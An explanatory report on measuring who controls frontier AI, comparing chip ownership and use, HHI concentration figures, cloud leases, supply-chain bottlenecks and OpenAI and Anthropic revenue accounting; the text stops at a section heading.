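# Measuring who controls frontier AI: what shares of compute, money and giving show about lasting power

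## What a concentration figure measures, and what it leaves out

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Training one takes so many specialised chips, and so much money, that only a few organisations do it. Economists, regulators and journalists therefore want to know how far those organisations, their suppliers and their funders control the technology. Most answers start from a measure of concentration, the degree to which a few holders account for most of a total, such as chips, revenue, spending, donations or income. The figure usually describes a single date.

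People often draw conclusions about control from such a figure with little further argument. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will hold most of the world's usable AI computing capacity by 2028. *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* ("By 2028, most of the world's AI compute will belong to just two companies"), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reported the forecast and described the result as a monopoly over computing infrastructure. But the forecast is only about the quantity of chips. It doesn't show whether the two companies will own them, who could take them away, or what the companies could make anyone else do with them.

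### Who the actors are

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides the industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. The chip makers are at the bottom. Nvidia designs AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits. The capacity of these chips is called compute. The owners of large data centres are the next layer up, and they run the chips for their own products or rent them out. The largest owners are called hyperscalers, which here means Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the models, and many other firms build applications on them.

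Some actors are outside the layers. Venture funds and other investors supply capital and take ownership stakes. Governments regulate AI, pay for research and buy the products. Donors fund non-profits that work on AI safety or policy, and some also give to political campaigns.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) points out that one organisation can appear in several of these roles. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and sells applications. Frost and colleagues found that the large listed American AI companies worked in two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. OpenAI and Anthropic have a much smaller position in chips and data centres, which they are building through partnerships and investment deals. A table of model developers would list them beside Google, though they depend on suppliers for computing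 that Google can largely provide for itself. Cen and colleagues count such dependence as a source of power in its own right, and a firm's share within one layer does not measure it.

### Four claims behind one percentage

Suppose a company has 40% of an important stock of chips. A writer who cites that figure may mean only that the company holds the chips. Often the writer also means that the company has the right to decide how they are used, that it changes what happens in the world, or that it will still be doing so in ten years.

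One of these claims can be true without the others. A data centre owner who has leased out every chip for five years still holds the resource, but the tenant chooses which models to train. The lease gives the tenant a control right, which is a legal or contractual power to make, block or reverse a decision. A government agency that owns no chips may also have the authority to stop a training run. Influence is a change in an outcome that would not have happened without the actor. A trusted adviser can have it without ownership or authority. Durable power is control or influence that persists through changes in markets, technology, leadership and government.

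Much of the disagreement about AI companies is over whether one of these claims follows from another. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power, although it puts the top companies within a few months of one another in capability. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The estimate for routes involving a company leader is lower, at about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which has the means to stop it. These numbers are largely gut estimates, but the reasoning is useful here because a larger share of the world's chips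 would not by itself remove the government's ability to stop the company.

### Power as a change in what others do

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, published in 1957, proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" passing drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even though every driver complies, because they would have kept right anyway. A police officer who turns the same traffic off its usual course does have power. Dahl wrote the amount of power, M, as a difference between two probabilities:

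M = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

In his example, the Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 if the president makes a televised appeal and 0.1 if not, so M, the difference, is 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, M is zero no matter what A owns.

Dahl treated resources as the base of power, which he called "inert, passive". An actor has to exploit the base by some means, such as a threat or a promise, and the range of responses this produces is the scope of the actor's power. Ranking actors' power by their resources therefore assumes that larger bases produce larger responses. Checking that assumption means estimating what others would have done without the actor, which nobody can observe directly. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index of AI actors' power with components close to Dahl's bases,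 means, scope and degree, of which a chip count would cover only the bases.

Dahl also described how hard influence is to measure even where records are good. With two colleagues, he ranked 34 US senators by their apparent influence on votes between 1946 and 1954. Senator Magnuson came out near the top on foreign policy and near the bottom on taxes and the economy, so a single overall ranking would have been misleading. The researchers had no record of what senators did before each vote, so they used the votes themselves. This led to what Dahl called the problem of the chameleon, in which a senator who merely guesses which side will win, and votes with it, scores as highly influential. A company that endorses each regulation once it looks certain to pass would wrongly appear influential in the same way.

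Dahl's measure requires a decision to observe. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that an actor can also work to sustain values and rules of procedure that keep an issue from coming up. If this succeeds completely, researchers have no decision on the issue to study. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they named this practice "nondecision-making", which means limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues.

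Their best example came from Dahl's own research on New Haven. A citizens' commission there had neither initiated nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it was virtually powerless. *Two Faces of Power* suggested that the commission might instead have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would have fought. But anticipation can also make a weak actor look strong. Bachrach and Baratz noted that a president who sends Congress only bills it already likes will see them all pass, but may have no power over Congress.

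On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the task of receiving reports or imposing sanctions. The companies may have kept outside enforcement off the agenda. But the president may never have wanted enforcement, in which case the companies had no influence on that point. Neither the text nor the companies' market shares can show which explanation is right, but evidence of what officials had proposed earlier, and why they dropped it, could.

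Bachrach and Baratz went further than Dahl on resources and denied that anyone can possess power. Whether a threat works depends on what the threatened party values and whether it believes the threat. Their example was the quarrel between the United States and General de Gaulle in the early 1960s. American nuclear weapons protected Western Europe, but the United States could not use that protection to change French policy, because withdrawing it would have been a disaster for America as well. A chip supplier is in a similar position if it depends on the customer it would like to threaten.

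### Shares, squares and denominators

The simplest measure of concentration is the top-n share, the sum of the n largest shares. In an invented market where firms A, B, C and D sell 40, 30, 20 and 10 units out of 100, the top-one share is 40% and the top-two share is 70%. The top-four share is 100%, and it would still be 100% if A sold 97 units and the others one each.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) picks up that difference. It is the sum of the squared shares of all holders:

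HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large holders extra weight. With shares in per cent, the invented market scores 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, while the lopsided version scores 9,412, close to the maximum of 10,000 for a single seller. Some papers use fractions instead of percentages, which turns 3,000 into 0.30. Dividing 1 by the index in this form gives the effective number, which is the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same index. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.3.

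All of these figures depend on the denominator, the total against which the analyst measures each firm. Suppose the 100 units are subscriptions to advanced AI models, and total sales of AI software of every kind are 400 units, with the other 300 coming from 300 tiny sellers. Suppose also that hospitals buy 12 of the advanced subscriptions, ten from D and two from A. The firms stay the same in every row of this table.

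| Market | Total units | A | B | C | D | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced models | 100 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| All AI software | 400 | 10% | 7.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 206 | 48 |
| Advanced models for hospitals | 12 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 83% | 7,222 | 1.4 |

Firm A leads the advanced market but has only a modest share of software as a whole. Firm D, the smallest of the four, dominates the hospital market. Which row matters depends on what buyers could switch to, which the shares don't measure.

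The same pattern appears in real data on AI. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an HHI of about 490 for the organisations that released frontier models in 2025, equivalent to about 20 equal developers. Grouped by country, the same releases were 48% Chinese and 41% American. Those two shares alone contribute about 4,000 points, so the effective number of countries is at most two and a half. Akimitsu also calculated an HHI of about 1,150 for usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many companies' models, which is equivalent to about nine equal players. One could therefore accurately report that the frontier has twenty players, nine or two. The figure of twenty is the least reliable guide to who matters, because a release count gives an obscure model the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users.

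The denominator can also be given only in a footnote. Frost and colleagues report that the American giants accounted for nearly 70% of all deals in the market for AI models in the latest period. They count only deals by AI producers, so the total excludes a venture fund that invests in AI but doesn't produce it. At the other extreme, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, identified 1,246 AI-producing firms in 32 economies. Almost any single company can look small when measured against that many firms.

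American antitrust agencies use the HHI when they review mergers. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) classes a market of 1,000 to 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and anything higher as highly concentrated. The threshold for "highly concentrated" is a convention. It was 2,500 between 2010 and 2023, so a market of five equal firms, with an index of 2,000, became "highly concentrated" when the agencies changed their guidelines. The agencies also don't treat the index as proof. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a merger that adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market is presumed illegal, but the companies may rebut the presumption. Economists have good reason for the same caution, as Akimitsu notes in reviewing their work, because concentration can rise simply when efficient firms win customers from less efficient ones.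 In this report, the HHI is an indicator, an observable quantity that serves as evidence about something nobody can observe directly.

### One date or many

A snapshot measures how something is distributed at one date or over one short period. A panel measures the same firms or people repeatedly. Two invented industries show what a series of snapshots can miss. Each has three firms, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% every year, for an HHI of 3,800. In the first industry the same firm always has the largest share, while in the second the three firms rotate, so that each leads one year in three.

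An analyst with only the annual indices could not tell the industries apart, even with thirty years of them. With the firms' names attached, the contrast is plain. This year's leader is certain to lead next year in the first industry and certain not to in the second. Pooled over three years, the steady leader still has half of all sales, while each of the rotating firms has a third. Economists call such changes in who holds the largest shares, or in their order, turnover. (Milton Friedman made a similar comparison between two societies with equally unequal incomes.)

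High turnover is evidence against a particular firm having lasting control, but it is much weaker evidence that power has spread. In the rotating industry, the same three firms make every sale for thirty years. If one investor owned a controlling stake in all three, that investor would stay in control even as the top firm changed each year. Cotra observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are within months of each other, but the lead could pass among them many times without anyone else gaining a say. Upheaval may even shrink the group. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those of the railroad era could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. A panel should therefore also record which firms enter, which leave, and who owns those that remain.

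### Three tests for the evidence

Each kind of evidence in the sections that follow faces three questions.

How well a quantity is measured depends on the source of the numbers, the denominator and the date. Frost and colleagues, for example, put the listed AI giants at 30–40% of stock-market value in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands at the end of 2025. They use the value of whole companies, so the figure includes Apple's phones and Amazon's shops along with their AI. This makes it a sound measure of large technology companies' weight in those markets, but a poor measure of AI's weight.

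Evidence that a concentration figure tracks control has to connect the resource it measures to a control right, or to an outcome that would have been different without the resource's holder. A contract can establish the right. Influence is harder to show, and requires a credible estimate of Dahl's second probability, the chance that the outcome would have happened anyway.

*Does it predict later control?* A share can pass the other two tests and fail this one. The best evidence would be data over many years showing that past holders of similar shares kept their power through new technologies and new governments. Frontier AI is too young to have such data. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) argues that the market's structure is not settled and sketches four possible futures, which differ in whether models become interchangeable and in how much capital a newcomer needs. In one, scale keeps giving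 an advantage and the largest technology companies win. In another, which starts from the same shares, the cost of capable models falls sharply and more companies catch up.

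## Counting chips: who owns compute and who uses it

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, publishes two counts of the world's AI chips. *AI Chip Owners* divides them among the companies that own them. A newer count, released with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), estimates how much capacity five frontier developers have for research, training and serving customers. Google owned the most AI compute at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total, but OpenAI, which owned hardly any, may have been using more than Google's own AI lab.

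### A common unit for unlike chips

Adding up chips one by one would be misleading, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which are calculations on numbers stored in a short, low-precision form. Amazon's Trainium2 chip is rated at 1,299 trillion, so a million of them count as about 660,000 H100-equivalents. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

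The unit is based on the speed listed on a chip's specification sheet. The chip's performance in practice also depends on its memory, its software and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limiting factor. It is less accurate for inference, which means running a finished model for users, because inference often depends more on moving data.

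In November 2026 Epoch introduced a separate index for inference that adds memory and communication between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Li (2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*) applied the index to chip sales and found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. A company that bought mostly recent chips could therefore have a much larger share of the world's inference capacity than its share of H100-equivalents suggests. All the ownership and use figures below are in H100-equivalents.

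### From sales figures to owners

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each designer has sold, mostly from reported revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. Assigning Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips is simple because Epoch credits them to the companies that designed them.

Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the total, has many customers and rarely discloses what any one of them bought. It tells investors how much of its data-centre revenue comes from large cloud companies, usually about half, and financial analysts have estimated individual customers' shares. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025 and Meta at 9.3%. Epoch combines such estimates and adjusts them to fit Nvidia's own statements. For 2025 it raised Meta's share of data-centre revenue from about 11%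 to about 13%, because otherwise Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch also allows for discounts. If hyperscalers are half the market and pay 5–10% less than everyone else, they get 3–6% more chips per dollar than the average price would imply.

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers together owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Google owned the most, with about five million H100-equivalents, three-quarters of which were TPUs. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world total.

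These figures set a floor under the HHI for ownership. Google and Meta account for about 35 of the 71 percentage points, which leaves 36 for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The index is lowest if those three have equal shares:

0.25² + 0.10² + 3 × 0.12² ≈ 0.12

That is equivalent to at most about nine equal owners.

The estimate that hyperscalers own a large share of compute is fairly secure, since it rests on Nvidia's repeated statements to investors and on the large number of TPUs. The eight-point rise in that share is less certain. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected a double count of some of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by about 5%. An error of that size at only one of the two dates would shift a 71% share by more than three points. Epoch's TPU records also begin only in 2023, so the early figure may leave out some older Google chips and make the rise look a little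 steeper than it was.

Epoch uses the word "own" loosely, assigning chips to companies without legal or financial criteria. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, a large data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, but Epoch credits all of it to xAI, the developer founded by Elon Musk that is now part of SpaceX. Other data centres serve as collateral for loans. The count would not show a lender's claim on the chips, though that claim could matter a great deal if the borrower ran out of money.

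### From gigawatts to users

Epoch needs different evidence to estimate each developer's compute use, and the quality of that evidence varies. The estimates below are for December 2025. Each interval has a 90% probability of containing the true figure, according to Epoch's model.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
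| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Power capacity in a memo by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements and data-centre analysis |

OpenAI has disclosed that the electrical power of the data centres it uses rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from this power. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's suppliers installed Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia was selling them a few months earlier. It then divides the added power by the power that each type of chip and its surrounding equipment draw,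 which gives 1.74 million chips. A separate calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion in 2025 and the rental prices of the time, gives 1.64 million. The two estimates are close, which is good reason to trust the OpenAI figure.

The DeepMind figure depends much more on judgement. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch assumes 69% were up and running, with the rest in transit or awaiting installation. It then has to decide how much of the running fleet DeepMind used. Google has said that about half its capacity serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall:

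4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million

Epoch says this step involves "significant guesswork". The Meta estimate has the same weakness, because Meta also runs large AI systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, and it has not published how much of its compute they use.

Epoch's estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI had an interest in that comparison, and the figure seems high given reports that Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip. An Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented more elsewhere, which gives the figure some independent support.

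First place is uncertain because DeepMind could have had anything from well under OpenAI's median to well over the top of OpenAI's range. Epoch is almost certain that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic, even though their intervals also overlap. It derives both estimates from power capacity, so some errors would raise or lower the two together, and OpenAI had also raised far more money. The main uncertainty about DeepMind, by contrast, is how Google divides its chips internally, which is unrelated to OpenAI's power supply.

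### One set of medians, two answers

The five medians add up to 6.13 million H100-equivalents. Measured against that total, the developers' shares are about 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%, and the HHI is:

0.284² + 0.258² + 0.194² + 0.163² + 0.100² ≈ 0.22

This is equivalent to 4.5 equal users. It measures only how evenly these five developers divided the compute they used. The split was quite even, since five exactly equal users would score 0.20. But Epoch chose the five, so the effective number could not have exceeded five, whatever happened in the rest of the industry.

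The index also barely changes when the leader changes. If OpenAI were at the bottom of its interval and DeepMind at the top of its own, DeepMind would have twice OpenAI's compute and the index would be 0.25. With the positions reversed, the index would be 0.24.

The same five medians are much smaller as shares of all the AI compute in the world. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of those were operating. OpenAI's share of the operating total is 11% and SpaceXAI's is 4%. The squares of the five shares add up to only about 0.03.

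This figure measures the weight of the five in all AI computing, including recommendation systems, image generators, scientific models and the many smaller language-model developers. It leaves out every other user, so it is not a full HHI. The other users had about 9.9 million H100-equivalents, and the true index depends on how that capacity was divided. The index would stay near 0.03 if thousands of small users shared it, but would be about 0.07 if ten users split it equally, the same as for a market of 14 equal users. The 16 million total is also uncertain. If chips take two quarters to install, the operating total would fall to about 12 million, and the same five medians would contribute 0.06 instead of 0.03.

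The index for the five alone is more relevant to the present frontier. Who could join the frontier depends on who else has enough chips and could redirect them. Meta, which is in the table, is an example. Its lab used about half of the company's running chips, and management could move more of the rest from advertising to frontier models without buying any more.

These figures all describe one month, and the total is growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, shipped two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than the median for any developer in the table. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026)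 reports Epoch's count of more than 60 very large sites, which together have 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed compute. Taken literally, this implies a world total of about 44 million by July 2026, although some of those sites were still under construction.

### Renting from a rival

Most of the gap between the two counts comes from renting. Cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud firm CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and from Google, which also competes with it.

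xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, to train its own models, and SpaceX acquired it when it bought xAI. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (more than 220,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, a year's rent would be more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

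SpaceX still owns the leased chips, so the lease did not change the ownership count, but a count by user moves them from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. Reassigning the Colossus 1 chips alone in the December figures would raise Anthropic to about 1.47 million H100-equivalents, not far behind DeepMind, and cut SpaceXAI to about a third of a million. An analyst who judged developers' strength by chip ownership would credit SpaceXAI with chips that are running Anthropic's models.

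Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. Although Google owns more compute than anyone else, it was short of capacity it could use immediately.

It is also sometimes unclear who uses a chip. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. A developer may earn money from these chips without being able to switch them to research. Epoch leaves most of this capacity out of OpenAI's total but includes it in Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for the chips and books the revenue. This capacity made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025, so that total includes some compute outside Anthropic's operational control.

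The gap between who owns compute and who uses it may narrow. Anthropic has planned to buy large numbers of TPUs for itself, and Klein (2026) even says in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that the labs are "becoming hyperscalers".

### When an owner can withhold capacity

A company that rents chips to a developer has power over it if the company can change what the developer does by taking the chips away or credibly threatening to. This is difficult during a lease, because an owner that cut off a paying tenant would ordinarily be in breach of contract. Epoch cites an analyst firm that describes five-year contracts as typical for large cloud deals. The owner has much more freedom when the lease expires or the tenant asks for more chips.

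Because the industry is growing fast, developers that lease compute constantly ask for more. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, so about two-thirds of its year-end capacity had been added that year. Long leases protect the compute a developer already has better than its standing against competitors, because an owner could honour every existing contract and still hold the developer back by refusing to supply more.

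How much a refusal would hurt a developer depends on whether it can get chips elsewhere. If another cloud company has suitable idle chips, the developer can sign with that company and lose little. Spare chips have been scarce in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% during the year, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Emberson and Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for the output of AI models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. In November, Epoch still described chip demand as exceeding supply. This scarcity gives every owner more bargaining power, but it is not evidence that any owner has used that power to shut out a competitor. In the Colossus deals, a company instead supplied a competitor at a high price.

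Developers have responded by adding cloud suppliers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in 2026, and Anthropic added CoreWeave and SpaceX. This makes developers less dependent on any one supplier, but how much less varies by chip. Epoch estimates that Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025. Only Amazon offers these chips in quantity, so replacing that capacity would mean moving the work to different hardware.

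Chip owners can also depend on the companies that use their chips. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. CoreWeave owns the chips, but it could hardly carry out a threat against either customer without hurting itself, much like the United States in its quarrel with de Gaulle.

The plainest case of withholding is the United States government's restriction, since 2022, on sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, even though the government owns few of those chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers have bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia through official channels, and that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million more in 2024 and 2025. Chinese companies also reportedly rent American chips in data centres abroad, which the rules still allowed in early 2026. The restrictions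 were therefore leaky and limited ownership more than use, but they may still have had a large effect. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Measuring American influence from those shares would require knowing how much China would have bought without the controls.

### Bottlenecks further up the supply chain

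Data centre owners buy from a much smaller group of firms. Akimitsu compares the stages of AI production on the HHI scale, where 10,000 means one seller, and finds that concentration rises steeply from cloud services to chip-making equipment.

| Stage | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, by revenue | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
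| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Advanced packaging joins the two, and lithography machines print the circuits. Where Akimitsu knows only the leading firm's share, the index is that share squared. A 90% share therefore gives 8,100, and the true figure is slightly higher.

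For AI chips, Akimitsu reports a leading share of 86%, which on its own would contribute about 7,400 points. The share again depends on what is counted. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts Nvidia at just over 60% of total computing capacity, counting the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Google's TPUs give it an alternative to Nvidia that Oracle, for instance, does not have.

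Google's own chips don't free it from the suppliers Nvidia depends on. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, the processor part of the chip. A designer that needs more logic can try to outbid makers of phones and computers, but for packaging and memory it competes almost entirely with other AI chip designers. Until suppliers build more of those two, one company's gain is largely another's loss.

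Akimitsu argues that the danger at such stages is losing the supply altogether, because a higher price would do little damage. A standard result is that a 1% rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by about θ per cent, where θ is the input's share of that cost. For gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts, θ is close to zero, so even a large price increase would hardly affect the cost of a chip. But a complete loss of gallium would stop production of any chip that cannot be made without it.

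The argument works well for gallium but less well for Nvidia. Chips make up more than half the capital cost of an AI data centre, so a chip supplier can pressure its customers through price alone, or by deciding who gets new chips first.

A high index at one of these stages is better evidence of possible control than a high share of data centres, because the customer has so few alternatives. Akimitsu treats such control as durable, but the index measures only the market in 2025, and shortages have already shifted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies packaging as the main constraint on AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, and by November 2026 Klein was describing tight memory supplies. TSMC's freedom is also limited, because four designers take nearly all of its advanced packaging. If it refused one of them, it would have few customers for that capacity other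 than the company's direct competitors.

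## Company accounts: revenue, spending and commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips, and counting chip ownership leaves out their revenue, spending and contracts. Some of Anthropic's figures are now public. On 2 November 2026 it added third-quarter results to its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, and its shares began trading later that month. Figures for OpenAI still come mainly from what it tells investors and what those investors pass on to journalists.

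Revenue is what a company earned from sales over a past period. A run rate extrapolates recent revenue to a full year, so it is partly a forecast. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy something later, and most of its cost enters the accounts only as the supplier delivers.

Revenue is evidence that customers want the product and that the company can pay for more computing. Capital spending is evidence of who will hold the chips. Neither gives anyone a right to decide anything, but a purchase commitment does, because it is a contract that gives rights to both the buyer and the supplier.

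### Two ways to book one sale

Customers can buy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models directly or through a cloud company. The two developers record the cloud sales differently, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Suppose, for illustration, that a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as an expense, which accountants call gross reporting. On certain partner sales, OpenAI books only its own $80 share as revenue, which they call net reporting. Either developer ends up with $80, and both methods comply with American accounting rules.

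The difference is large enough to change which company looks bigger. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for July to September as $16,956 million, or about $68 billion a year. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue for September was almost $50 billion, according to a Reuters source in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. News outlets had earlier reported about $70 billion. Mills found that the higher figure came from an attempt to count OpenAI's partner sales in full so that investors could compare the company with Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a newer figure for Anthropic, a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October.

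| Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (third quarter × 4) | $50 billion (net) | 42% |
| $68 billion (third quarter × 4) | $70 billion (gross) | 51% |
| $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (net) | 38% |
| $81 billion (end of October) | $70 billion (gross) | 46% |

The periods match only roughly. The $68 billion is based on average sales over three months, while OpenAI's figures are for September, the last of the three. If both companies were growing, this makes OpenAI look larger by comparison. The $81 billion is about a month newer than OpenAI's figures, which makes Anthropic look larger. OpenAI's lead in the second row is too small to be reliable given these mismatches.

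Gross revenue is better for comparing how much customers spend on the two companies' models, and net revenue is better for comparing how much the companies have left to spend. The 42% figure isn't suited to either comparison because it sets OpenAI's net revenue against Anthropic's gross revenue. Subtracting the cloud companies' cut from Anthropic's total as well would raise OpenAI's share above 42%, by an amount that depends on how much Anthropic sells through partners.

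Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Mills cites, says the difference comes from how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. The choice of method is therefore weak evidence about control. If OpenAI is right to book some sales net, a cloud company stands between it and those customers and might be able to steer them towards another developer's model.

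The same problem affects claims about when one company overtook the other. Epoch AI extrapolated past growth and estimated that Anthropic would pass OpenAI around August 2026, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI's at just over $40 billion in August. It adds that Anthropic's accounting inflates its figure relative to OpenAI's, which explains some of the gap. Whichever company is ahead, their combined $105 billion is more than half of a generative AI market that the research firm Exponential View estimates at nearly $200 billion a year.

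### Who pays for the data centres

The owners of data centres spend far more than either developer earns. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, a Fortune article from October 2026, put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These plans total as much as $740 billion, eleven times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue.

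These plans are a good guide to who will own the next data centres, although the totals also cover assets that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. They don't reliably show who will use the chips, because Anthropic will rent part of what Amazon, Google and Microsoft build. Adding Anthropic's commitments to those companies' capital spending would therefore count some chips twice.

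*Who Pays for the AI Buildout?* (Zinner, 2026) distinguishes builders that can wait for AI revenue, because their older businesses bring in cash, from builders that need fresh capital. Oracle is in the second group. In the year to May 2026, its operations produced $32 billion in cash, but it spent nearly $56 billion on capital projects and raised $46 billion from notes, loans and other borrowing. It also had $638 billion of signed contracts that it had not yet delivered, and large AI customers accounted for much of the recent increase. Oracle will own a great deal of computing, but its lenders have a claim on its income and its plans depend on a few customers honoring their contracts.

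### Anthropic's $900 billion of promises

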